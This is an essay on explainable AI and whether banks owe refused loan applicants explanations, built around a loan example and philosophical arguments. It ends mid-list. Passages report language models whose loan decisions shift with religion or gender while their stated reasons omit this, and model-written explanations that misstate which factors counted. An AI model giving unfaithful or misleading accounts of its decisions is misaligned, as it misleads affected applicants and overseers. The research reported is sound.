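# Combining ethical argument and user research to decide which values explainable AI should serve

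## Explainable AI and the two kinds of question about user values

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) covers the methods and designs that let people understand how or why an AI system produced an output. Its supporters also expect explanations to help people trust the systems that deserve trust, keep control over their own decisions, notice unfair treatment and challenge mistakes. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 100 publications and extracted 29 such aims, including acceptance and verification.

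That list raises two different questions. The first is empirical, and surveys and experiments can answer it: do people want explanations, and how do explanations affect them? The second is normative and takes moral argument: which explanations does a bank or a hospital owe people, and which aim should give way when two of them conflict? People easily confuse the two questions because "user values" can mean what users happen to care about, or what deserves protection whether they care about it or not.

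### A refused loan

A loan application illustrates both questions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and whose bank refuses her a loan with the help of a model. Suppose also that she has repaid every earlier debt on time, and that her application follows the process that *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) describes as typical for mortgages. An AI system screens the file and makes a preliminary recommendation, a loan officer reviews it and makes the final decision, and the applicant receives the decision with some explanation.

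The loan officer is a *user*, someone who works with the system's output, as a doctor does with a diagnostic program. The applicant is an *affected person*, someone the output helps to make a decision about, as a patient is. Langer and colleagues add developers, deployers and regulators, and note that one person can belong to several groups. According to Cheng and colleagues, the officer needs a precise account of the risks that cites the evidence in the file, while the applicant needs a plain, respectful explanation she can act on. The applicant never uses the model, so even a careful survey of loan officers is weak evidence about what she wants.

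### Why the model may be opaque

Banks have long scored applicants with models that anyone can read. A scorecard sorts each fact about the applicant into bands, assigns points to each band and adds up the applicant's points. The points usually come from logistic regression, a statistical formula in which each factor has a fixed weight. A newer technique, gradient boosting, adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Anyone could follow a single tree, but no one can keep hundreds in mind at once. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, point out that such an ensemble also has no table of weights to give a regulator.

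The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin applied the term "black box" both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps proprietary (Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Disclosing a proprietary function ends the secrecy but doesn't make the function less complicated. Even the people who build a neural network can watch every weight change during training and still not understand how the network learned, partly because small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones later, as Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*.

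Lenders accept opaque models for their accuracy, but the gain varies. Kanziga and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter (0.5 is guessing). On Taiwanese credit data, boosted trees reached about 0.775 and logistic regression about 0.719. On East African data, where the task was to predict who holds a bank account, the gap was only about 0.02. Rudin had called the general trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) came close to showing this for one set of consumer loans, on which readable models with ten features performed comparably to an opaque benchmark. A bank that uses an opaque model has therefore usually chosen to do so, and arguments about what it owes the applicant shouldn't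 treat the opacity as unavoidable.

### What each form of explanation gives the applicant and the officer

With an *inherently interpretable model*, the explanation is the model itself. Suppose the bank uses a scorecard with a pass mark of 65. The applicant gets 30 points for income, 12 for her account balance and 15 for her repayment record, which makes 57, and the refusal letter can list these scores. The officer can see the whole card, so he can check the addition and notice what the card leaves out, such as the better-paid job that she starts next month. Rudin counts this as a main advantage of readable models, since decision-makers often have information that the model lacks. But a model that is open to inspection can still be hard to understand. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a study of rules for financial decisions, notes that rule lists and trees become harder to follow as they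 grow.

Now suppose the bank uses boosted trees, so a separate procedure has to explain each prediction afterwards. *Feature attribution* divides responsibility for one prediction among the applicant's characteristics. The most common method, SHAP, averages each characteristic's effect on the prediction over all possible combinations of the others. Say the model puts her risk of default at 31%, against an average of 20%, and the bank refuses anyone above 25%. SHAP might divide the 11-point difference into +8 for her balance, +5 for her income and −2 for her repayment record, which worked in her favour. The officer would see these figures as a bar chart, and the applicant would probably get a sentence saying that her balance and income were the main reasons.

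That sentence doesn't tell the applicant how much more she would need to earn or save, but people look for such answers anyway. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of readers who take more from explanations than the explanations support, showed participants the feature importances for an applicant called Alex and asked what Alex could change to reach a certain score. Rudin objects more fundamentally that an after-the-fact explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and the bank could use it instead. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, conclude that experts should certify how well opaque systems perform and stop trying to explain them to users after the fact. Certification might satisfy a regulator, but it would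 not tell the applicant anything about her own case.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision, for example "with $3,000 more income you would have been approved." It is short, needs no statistics, and gives the officer a sense of how close the case was to the threshold. Several counterfactuals can hold for the same person, so someone has to choose one. In an example from Günther and colleagues, the bank advises the applicant to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She might plan to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that extra income can't hurt her chances and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Günther and colleagues show that with a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many trees, either assumption can fail while the explanation remains formally correct. She would not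 learn this from the letter, so they want lenders to state the conditions under which the advice holds.

Banks can also have a *language model* write the explanation, for example by turning SHAP figures into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models do this for people with adverse predictions in credit, employment and education, and checked the texts against the figures. The models got the direction of a factor's influence right in 71% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the errors presented a favourable factor as a reason for the refusal. An applicant's letter might then say that her repayment record counted against her when it had helped, which sounds plausible, and she has no way to find out that it is false. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to write one version for officers and another for consumers,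 and consumers rated its texts above the untrained model's for clarity, fairness and trustworthiness. Such ratings offer little protection against these errors, because a false letter can also be clear and polite.

In another arrangement, the language model makes the recommendation itself and then gives its reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, changing one detail at a time. In some of the models, changing the applicant's gender, religion, ethnicity or command of English shifted approval rates by roughly 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and these details were mostly absent from the stated reasons. With one model, a single sentence about the applicant's religion could reverse the decision, and the written reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version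 and acceptable in the other.

Some evidence suggests that models' explanations of their own answers are informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar cases. Across 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observer's errors. Yet 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly, and the observers were language models, so the result is weak evidence about loan applicants. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had models edit an input until their own prediction changed. Larger models did better, but not reliably enough to make testing unnecessary. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these experiments, and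 the rates may well have improved, but a fluent explanation still doesn't prove that the reasons it gives produced the output.

### Values, standards and preferences

A *value* is something people consider worth protecting or promoting, such as fairness or autonomy. A *desideratum* is something more specific that a group wants from a system or its explanations. For instance, loan applicants may want a letter without jargon. An *ethical standard* is a requirement that someone defends by moral argument, and it applies whether or not anyone asks for it. For example, a bank must not refuse a loan because of the applicant's religion, even if no applicant has ever raised the matter.

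An explanation can satisfy a desideratum without serving the value behind it. Langer and colleagues distinguish between a system being fair and a person being able to know whether it is. Explanations mostly help people know. If the bank's model is biased, a perfect explanation lets the applicant see the bias, but she still has no loan until somebody acts on it.

*Preferences* are what people want, and researchers study them in different ways. A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants or chooses in a hypothetical question. For example, an applicant marks a full explanation of any refusal as very important in a survey. A *revealed preference* is what her actual choices suggest she wants. When she receives a refusal letter with a link to the full explanation, she never opens it. An *informed preference* is what she would want if she had the relevant facts and time to reflect. After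 learning that some refusals rest on a wrong entry in the file and thinking about it for an evening, she decides that she wants the complete list of factors.

Each of these has a weakness as a guide to her real preference. She didn't have to give anything up to answer the survey. She may have left the link unopened because she was indifferent, or only because the print was small and she was having a bad day. And to find out what she would want if informed, a researcher must first decide which facts are relevant, and that decision isn't purely empirical.

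### Why a poll cannot settle what the bank owes

Suppose a well-run poll finds that 70% of loan applicants do not want an explanation when a bank refuses them. It follows that banks owe them none only if we add a normative premise, such as "banks owe applicants only what most applicants want", and the poll contains no evidence for that premise. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought" and usually trace it to David Hume, who complained in 1740 that moralists move from one to the other without explaining how.

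There are good reasons to doubt the missing premise. The other 30% of applicants may have a claim that the majority's preference can't override. A person can also decline something she is owed. A creditor who doesn't want her money back today is still owed it, and an applicant who throws the explanation away may still have been entitled to it. Explanations may also protect people other than the reader, if they help to expose a pattern of discrimination that no single applicant could see. The existence of a law doesn't establish the premise either. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives affected persons a right to an explanation under certain conditions, but that is another fact, which leaves open whether the law is a good one.

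The inference fails in the other direction too. If 90% of applicants wanted the bank's complete scoring rules, that would not oblige the bank to publish them. Langer and colleagues accept that some desiderata will turn out to have no moral or legal justification. Their mildest example is a job candidate who asks why she scored badly on a selection test, when a full answer could let later candidates game the test.

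The poll is still relevant. If the bank's duty depends on what serves applicants' interests, then what applicants want is evidence about those interests, though not conclusive evidence.

### Why ethical argument needs facts

Moral arguments about explanation nearly always contain an empirical premise, which often goes unexamined. For example, one might argue that banks should make it possible for applicants to get mistaken refusals corrected, that counterfactual explanations make this possible, and that banks should therefore provide them. The first premise is normative and hard to dispute, but the second is an empirical claim about what these explanations achieve, and it is doubtful. If a clerk had wrongly entered an applicant's income as $40,000, the explanation "with $3,000 more income you would have been approved" would not show her the error, because it doesn't include the income figure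 the bank used.

In *Explanation needs and ethical demands* (2024), Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues warn against treating explainability as a value in itself, since explanations are not automatically useful, appropriate or even called for. If explanations matter because of their effects, somebody has to check that they have those effects. Most of the papers that Langer and colleagues sorted in 2021 simply asserted the benefit. For autonomy, they listed nine papers, none of which tested the claim empirically. Trust had attracted more research, but the results were discouraging. Two papers reported supporting evidence, three had mixed findings and six were inconclusive.

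Ethical argument also relies on assumptions about what people care about. One might argue that the bank owes the applicant reasons because she needs them to plan her life, or because a refusal without reasons treats her with contempt. If research found that hardly anyone uses such reasons in planning, the first argument would be much weaker. The second might survive, but it too depends partly on how people in her position understand a refusal without reasons. Two methods for combining argument and findings are value sensitive design, which involves studying the values at stake while a system is being built, and reflective equilibrium, which involves adjusting moral judgments, principles and background beliefs to one another until they fit.

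A duty can still hold when an empirical premise used to support it is false. If counterfactual letters don't help people correct mistakes, the bank may still owe the applicant a way to get mistakes in her case corrected. It would need another method, perhaps a readable scorecard or an officer with time to go through the file with her.

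## Philosophical arguments about when an explanation is owed

### Whether explanations are valuable in themselves

Anyone who argues that a bank owes a refused applicant an explanation has to say why the explanation is valuable. An explanation has *instrumental value* if it helps bring about something else worth having, and *intrinsic value* if it is worth having for its own sake. If explanations have only instrumental value, a bank that reliably produces the same benefits in other ways may not owe the applicant one. If they also have intrinsic value, an applicant who doesn't get one loses something, even if the refusal was right and she would never have used the explanation.

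Alpsancar and colleagues defend the instrumental view and sort the purposes people ascribe to explainable AI into four kinds. *Functional* purposes arise in development, such as when an engineer debugs a model. *Epistemic* purposes arise in research, where scientists use AI to gain knowledge. *Economic* purposes, such as keeping users satisfied, arise when a company deploys a system. *Ethical, political and legal* demands arise when society governs AI through codes and regulations.

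A company can easily assume that if users are satisfied with its explanations, it has met its ethical obligation to them. For example, a bank might replace its long refusal letters with short, friendly ones and see complaints fall by half. Applicants find the new letters easier to read, so the change meets a real need. But if complaints fell because the letters no longer state the income figure that the bank used, applicants with a wrong entry in their file are worse off and don't know it.

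On the opposing view, explanations matter apart from their further effects, because a system that no one can explain can dehumanize the people subject to it. Philosophers have argued for this from participation, from knowledge and from actualization. The argument from participation might be that a bank that gives an applicant reasons along with its verdict lets her take part in a decision about her own life, instead of treating her as an object to be processed. Receiving reasons may itself be a way of taking part in the decision, as voting is a way of taking part in an election, in which case the explanation is not merely a means to participation. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, also look beyond useful effects and ground explainable AI in moral duties and reciprocity.

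The intrinsic view explains why people feel insulted when a powerful institution refuses them without giving a reason, even if the refusal was correct. It is less helpful for judging how much this insult matters. Hardly anyone thinks that senders are owed an explanation when a spam filter blocks their email, and most people would accept some lack of explanation to avoid a missed cancer. So even someone who thinks explanations have intrinsic value needs a further argument about which decisions call for them.

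### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, offers such an argument, and much of the later debate responds to it. Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a constraint on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. The constraint has to protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a tolerable cost. A cost is tolerable if no one could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it. The argument then has four premises:

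1. People have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy* when they deal with hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque rules and opaque algorithms threaten this interest.
3. Explanations in terms of the rules protect the interest better than other information does.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.

If all four hold, people have a right to such explanations.

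Informed self-advocacy is a cluster of abilities that a loan applicant uses when she tells a regulator what she thinks of a proposed lending rule, arranges her finances to meet the rule, or gets a mistaken refusal corrected. Planning depends on correction, since it makes little sense to save for two years if a clerical error can undo the effort and no one will fix it. The interest in self-advocacy is weighty because the people who make and apply the rules hold power over her and may use it badly, and because she can't easily avoid their power. She can avoid a particular bank, but most people can't buy a house without credit.

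Vredenburgh begins with an example of opacity that predates AI. In Kafka's *The Trial*, the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. The modern counterpart is IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C. used in deciding which teachers to fire. The fired teachers could find no one to explain the decisions. The argument applies to secretive bureaucracies as well as algorithms, which matters when critics complain that AI gets special treatment.

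Vredenburgh's third premise calls for two kinds of explanation. A *normative explanation* states the rule and the main reasons for it. A bank might say that it refuses people whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of their income, because one missed pay cheque would put such borrowers in arrears. This helps people object to the rule or to its application. A *causal explanation* combines the rule with facts about what tends to produce the outcome it rewards. For example, borrowers who pay down their card debt become more likely to repay a loan. This helps people plan. Neither kind traces how the model produced its result for a particular applicant, so Vredenburgh's proposal differs from a right to counterfactuals or SHAP figures.

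Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness is not enough on its own. Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that the test might discriminate against people with bipolar disorder, which Behm had, and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would have done nothing, because they would not have known why the employer used the test or what was wrong with using it.

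The premise about cost faces a dilemma. A simple explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, while a detailed one may be too hard for her to follow, and tailoring an explanation to each person would be very expensive for the bank. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only high-level descriptions of the rules and giving people free access to experts and advocates. A general description helped welfare recipients in Australia, where an algorithm looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicized this method, recipients could correct mistakes without learning how the algorithm had handled their own files. Indiana's automation of its welfare system shows why people also need experts. Those who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker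 to tell them which form was missing.

How much an institution must explain also depends on the stakes. The right to an explanation doesn't apply when the stakes are low. If they are high and the decision distributes harms or entitlements, the right rules out procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply. If the decision distributes benefits instead, more abstract explanations may be enough. Vredenburgh adds that borrowers need more personal explanations in a society where poorer people depend on credit for their education, and less personal ones where banks have to use several different scoring models.

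This argument depends on experts more than the word "explanation" suggests. A letter stating the general lending rule won't show that a clerk entered the wrong income, so someone has to compare the rule with the applicant's file. Vredenburgh argues that experts are affordable because most of their knowledge is about the institution and they can reuse it for the next person. That is plausible for a welfare office, but no one has shown it for every institution the right would cover.

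### Whether anyone can supply the explanations

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can yield the explanations that would justify a right to explanation. Taylor's only assumptions about explanation in general are that a good one suits the context in which someone asks for it, and that one can at least partly explain an event by naming a *difference-maker*, a factor without which the event would not have happened.

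When a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history, the missing history is a difference-maker. Knowing this is enough for an applicant who only wants to know what to change, but one who suspects unfairness needs to know why loan history counts. It may indicate responsible use of credit, or it may merely correlate with affluence, in which case the bank is favouring people who already have money. To judge fairness, people therefore sometimes need a *reason explanation*, which gives the decision-maker's motivation.

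Taylor sees three problems. First, it is uncertain whether anyone can reliably extract difference-makers from complex systems. Second, reason explanations may not make sense for a machine, since asking an algorithm for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. Third, a right to such explanations would require far more openness than anyone demanded of bank managers. Taylor therefore recommends that society judge automated decisions by their outcomes. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, people have enough reason to object to it without finding out why it does so.

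The worry about difference-makers is weaker than it looks for a bank's model, because the bank can rerun even a complicated model with a higher income and see whether the answer changes. It is still hard to say what the model treats income as a sign of.

The applicant can ask the bank for reasons. The bank chose the model, the data and the prediction target, and it should be able to defend those choices. Taylor accepts that a system may have reasons "by proxy" in this way, but points out that companies often keep them secret. A right to explanation could remedy that secrecy, so the secrecy is hardly an argument against the right.

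Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, sharpen this reply by distinguishing *motivating reasons*, the considerations that actually moved someone to act, from *normative reasons*, the considerations that count in favour of the act. They agree that after-the-fact explanations of algorithms can't supply motivating reasons. But they hold that a justification needs only normative reasons, and that people can trust a justifiable model even if no one can explain it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that this kind of justification serves fairness, planning and the ability to challenge decisions better than openness about an algorithm's inner workings. Vredenburgh's normative explanations are similar, because they also give reasons for a rule without describing how the algorithm works.

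However, a sound justification can still conceal a wrong. Suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant whose debts are high enough to justify the refusal, but would have approved her with the same debts if she had belonged to a different religion. A letter that cites her debts gives a good reason for refusing her but hides the discrimination, which the bank would have to test the model with altered applications to find. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both what they believe about a person and how they act on those beliefs, and that automated systems sometimes violate these duties. A bank that lets the applicant's religion influence its decision arguably hasn't considered her case properly, even if it could defend the decision on other grounds.

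Judging by outcomes is therefore a necessary supplement, and it may detect discrimination better than any letter. It does much less for the individual applicant, who cannot learn from statistics on approvals by income group whether the bank misread her file. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, similarly argues that publishing a system's goals, performance and biases lets people protest against the system as a whole but gives them little help in challenging the reasoning behind a single decision. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve the individual's autonomy.

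### Whether explanations are the best remedy

A right to an explanation might be unjustified even if institutions could supply every explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider three possible rights: one to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, one based on the idea that public power needs public reasons, and one to a higher-level account of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the goods its supporters care about. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

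Anyone who calls errors that only an explanation would expose "rare" should give a rate, because even a low rate can affect many people. If a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year and 1% of those refusals are such errors, 1,000 people a year are wrongly refused a loan. Explanations can't be limited to these cases in advance, because neither the lender nor the applicant knows which cases they are. Vredenburgh notes that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether they should appeal.

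Karlan and Kugelberg are more convincing when they argue that explanations may not be the best remedy. A bank could have a second clerk check the data behind every refusal. That would catch a wrong income figure whether or not the applicant reads her letters, and it might cost less than a network of free experts. There are therefore serious alternatives to explanation for correcting clerical errors. There are fewer when the applicant wants to plan, because a second clerk can't tell her what to do differently next year, and fewer still when she disputes the rule itself.

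They also argue that defenders of the right draw an arbitrary line. Governments rely on complicated social and natural science to set policy, and no one thinks that every citizen is entitled to an explanation of, say, the atmospheric model behind an air quality limit. They ask why automated decisions should need more justification. This is a good objection to a right that covers only automated decisions, as some legal rights do. It has less force against Vredenburgh, whose argument covers any hierarchical institution that people can't avoid. Vredenburgh's own example of a normative explanation comes from policy. When a US agency proposes a new rule, it has to publish its reasons and the need for the rule, then invite comments. This doesn't give citizens the full scientific model, but Vredenburgh doesn't ask banks for their full model either.

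### When the criteria have to be discovered

Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation. To serve that interest, they say, an explanation must be *reliable*, meaning that it tracks the truth about the decision, and *verifiable*, meaning that someone can check it independently. In open-ended settings, where the criteria have to be discovered and cannot be stated beforehand, reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy. Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions and a structurally similar one in AI. They conclude that a general requirement of "thick" explanation would systematically make decisions worse.

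A bank that uses a published scorecard can give reasons that anyone can check by adding up the points. An investor who funds unusual new companies can't work this way, because she may notice something promising in a founder's plan that no checklist mentions. Her judgment may be good even though she can't fully explain it. If she had to justify every choice by criteria that outsiders could verify, she would tend to pick the companies that are easiest to justify and miss some of the best ones.

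Defenders of the right can reply that many of the decisions they worry about are not like this. Welfare eligibility, for example, rests on rules that a legislature wrote down. Consumer credit falls in between, because lenders learn from data which facts predict repayment but can often write the result down afterwards. The readable consumer-loan models described earlier lost little accuracy, which suggests that rules learned from data need not be opaque.

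They can also say that Vredenburgh doesn't ask for thick explanations, since abstract and somewhat inaccurate rules are sometimes enough, at least when the decision distributes benefits. But the further the stated rules depart from what the model does, the less an applicant can achieve by following them, and at some point the explanation no longer serves the interest that was supposed to justify it.

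A third reply is that a small loss of accuracy may be tolerable, but that loss also harms people. If readable rules wrongly refuse 12 creditworthy applicants in every 1,000 and an opaque model wrongly refuses 7, then using the readable rules denies 5 more people a loan so that others can have an explanation. Those 5 also have a complaint, and Vredenburgh's own test requires an arrangement that no one could reasonably reject. Whether they could reasonably reject this one depends on how large the loss of accuracy is and on what the explanations achieve for everybody else.

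Cordasco and Véliz think that legality, fairness and trust can still each justify a duty to give a thick explanation. Kim and Routledge (2021) had already proposed trust as the foundation in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. The choice of foundation affects who can claim an explanation. If the duty rests on fairness, a bank may have to explain a decision mainly when there are signs of discrimination, but if it rests on the applicant's interest in planning her life, she has a claim even when nobody suspects the bank of wrongdoing.

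### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Several of these objections assume that a more explainable system is a less accurate one. One version of this assumption is true by definition. Let *F* be all the models that a bank could train and *R* the readable ones among them. Because *R* is part of *F*, the best readable model can't beat the best model overall:

min error in *R* ≥ min error in *F*

But the two sides can be equal, and the inequality does not give the size of any gap. It also compares ideal models, whereas banks train theirs on limited data. A very flexible model can learn accidental patterns in that data, so a bank's readable model may do better on new applicants than its opaque one.

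This is why Rudin can call it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off, while a lender with a particular dataset still finds that they do. The credit studies described earlier contain both results. Buijsman cites four studies that looked for a clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy and failed to find one. A critic who appeals to the trade-off therefore has to show that it exists for the decision in question. (Whether the public would accept it where it does exist is a separate matter, which surveys have investigated.)

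Buijsman adds that the model's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure when a person makes the final decision. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, mainly because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with it. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of an AI system. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

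A readable model could lead to more correct decisions than an opaque one even if it makes more errors. In an invented example, an opaque model is right about 90 of 100 applicants to a bank, and the officer always follows it because he can't tell which 10 decisions are wrong. A readable model is right about only 88, but the officer uses its reasons to correct 4 of the 12 errors, and he wrongly overrides it once. The bank then makes 91 correct decisions instead of 90.

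The experiments do not show that explanations have this effect. Buijsman admits that common methods, such as feature importance scores and counterfactuals, have brought little or no improvement, and infers that they have so far failed to give people real understanding. That may be true, but this defence risks making the claim that explanations help untestable, because any explanation that fails to help can be dismissed as not a real explanation. A better test is to measure understanding separately, for example by asking people to predict the system's next output, and then check whether those who understand more also decide better.

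Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, there is no outcome-based argument against it. His practical proposal avoids the choice between better decisions and explainable ones by keeping AI out of decisions people might want to contest. In his health insurance example, a model automatically pays out straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who judge them without seeing any AI output. An employee can therefore explain every rejection to the claimant.

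A bank could copy this arrangement by letting the model approve loans but never refuse them. An officer would then make any refusal for his own reasons. However, he would know that the model had not approved the applicant, which might influence his judgment. The model could also approve members of one group more often than those of another, so that the second group faced human scrutiny more often. The bank could not detect this from any single refusal letter and would need outcome statistics of the kind that Taylor recommends.

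### The charge of a double standard

Some critics argue that human decision-makers are opaque too. A loan officer may refuse an applicant because he slept badly or disliked her accent, and then sincerely cite her short employment history as the reason. These critics ask why society should demand more from a model if it accepts the officer's account.

Treating the officer and the model alike could mean requiring less explanation from the model or more from the officer, so consistency alone doesn't favour the opaque model. Vredenburgh chooses the second option, applying the right to explanation to human institutions as well, and holds that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict.

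People and AI models may also differ in relevant ways. People often adjust their later behaviour to fit the reasons they give. A loan officer who tells one applicant that two years in a job is too short will feel some pressure to say the same to the next, even one he likes. Current explanation tools don't hold a model to its earlier explanations. In the loan experiment described earlier, a language model judged the same debt-to-income ratio in opposite ways. Researchers could test how consistently loan officers follow their own reasons by giving them the same paired applications. If the officers were just as inconsistent, this defence of a stricter standard for AI would fail.

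Scale provides another defence. An officer's prejudice affects the people who come to his desk, and an applicant may get a fairer hearing at another branch. When a bank uses one model everywhere, its errors affect her at every branch. Taylor mentions that the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further than most and argue for a higher standard of transparency for automated systems than for human beings. Scale may be a good reason for stricter testing, but it doesn't show that the bank has to explain each decision to each applicant, because the bank could find a widespread error through audits and correct it without contacting applicants.

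### Medicine, and what data could settle

The double-standard argument is strongest in medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons they don't understand. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Alex London concludes that it would be a mistake to put explainability before accuracy where doctors know little about the underlying causes. A less accurate system could harm patients by missing their disease or sending them for unnecessary tests. Buijsman also discusses Durán and Jongsma, who hold that doctors may trust an opaque system if it is reliable, which requires more than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail their standard even if it scored well, because experts have no reason to regard facial structure as an indicator of crime.

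By contrast, Buijsman cites Chan, who argues that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Others argue similarly that defendants should have a chance to speak in court even if the judges would reach the right verdict without hearing them. Related arguments concern fair procedures for allocating scarce treatment.

Researchers can test parts of this dispute. If London is right, patients should do better when doctors use the more accurate system, which a trial can check. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists and worked independently of the other. Screening became more sensitive and took less of the radiologists' time. Researchers can also measure how often doctors notice a system's errors with and without explanations. An explanation may add little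 when someone can check an output independently, such as by using a biopsy to check a suspicious scan. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) uses this kind of verifiability as a starting point for judging when explanations are useful.

Other parts of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data. Suppose two hospitals have the same survival rates, make the same number of errors and correct them equally well. In one, doctors can tell patients why they recommend a treatment. In the other, they can only say that the system is usually right. Someone who thinks the hospitals are equally good values explanations purely for their medical results, and should change position if those results change. Someone who thinks the second hospital treats its patients worse has an objection that further trials of survival rates couldn't resolve. Similarly, a trial can show that an explainable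 system misses three more cancers in every 10,000 patients, but not whether that is too many to accept in return for explanations.

Some questions are only partly empirical, such as whether patients need reasons to make autonomous decisions about treatment. One research team might count a decision as autonomous if the patient says she felt in control, and another only if she could describe the main alternatives and why she rejected them. The two teams could study the same patients and report opposite results.

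## Defining trust, autonomy and fairness so that they can be tested

The two research teams use the word "autonomy" for two different things, so studying more patients would not settle their disagreement. This problem is common in research on explainable AI. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed user studies up to 2022 and found that even studies with similar design goals measured the effects of explanations differently.

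To test whether an explanation serves a value, a researcher has to say whose value it is and what observation would count against the claim. For example, "Refusal letters should respect applicants' autonomy" doesn't specify anything she could observe, but she can test whether applicants can find a wrong income figure in their file after reading the letter. She can hand out letters with planted errors and count how many people find them. This test covers only part of what autonomy means, and deciding whether that part matters most requires philosophical argument.

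### From an explanation to a satisfied desideratum

Langer and colleagues describe the steps by which an explanation can benefit someone. An explainability approach, such as SHAP, provides explanatory information, such as a bar chart. The information improves a person's understanding of the system, which helps to satisfy a desideratum. Context affects the last two steps. A chart that a loan officer understands at his desk may mean nothing to an applicant who opens it on her phone. If the desideratum remains unsatisfied, the designers adapt the approach or try another.

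The model helps researchers find out why an explanation failed. Suppose a bank gives its officers SHAP charts, but their decisions don't improve. The charts may be inaccurate, or the officers may misread them. The officers may also read them correctly but avoid overriding the system because each override requires half an hour of paperwork. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they measure only the final decisions.

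Langer and colleagues distinguish two ways in which any desideratum, such as fairness, can be satisfied. It is *substantially* satisfied if the system has the property that people want, and *epistemically* satisfied if a person is in a position to know whether it does. Believing that the system has the property is not enough for either. If a bank's model is biased and an applicant concludes from a reassuring letter that it is fair, fairness is satisfied in neither sense, even though she would give the bank a high score in a survey.

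When an explanation helps an officer understand a recommendation better, he can sometimes both judge how much freedom the recommendation leaves him and decide more autonomously.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Since the benefit is supposed to come through understanding, researchers need a good way to measure it. Asking people whether they understand is a poor one. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain everyday objects and found that they systematically overestimated their own understanding. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, cite this study and propose that researchers look at what people can do instead. They group the relevant abilities into six clusters, which the scorecard with a pass mark of 65 can illustrate:

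- *Recognizing*: knowing what an output means, for example that 57 is a score and falls short of the pass mark.
- *Assessing*: judging whether an output is adequate, for example noticing that the score rests on a wrong income figure.
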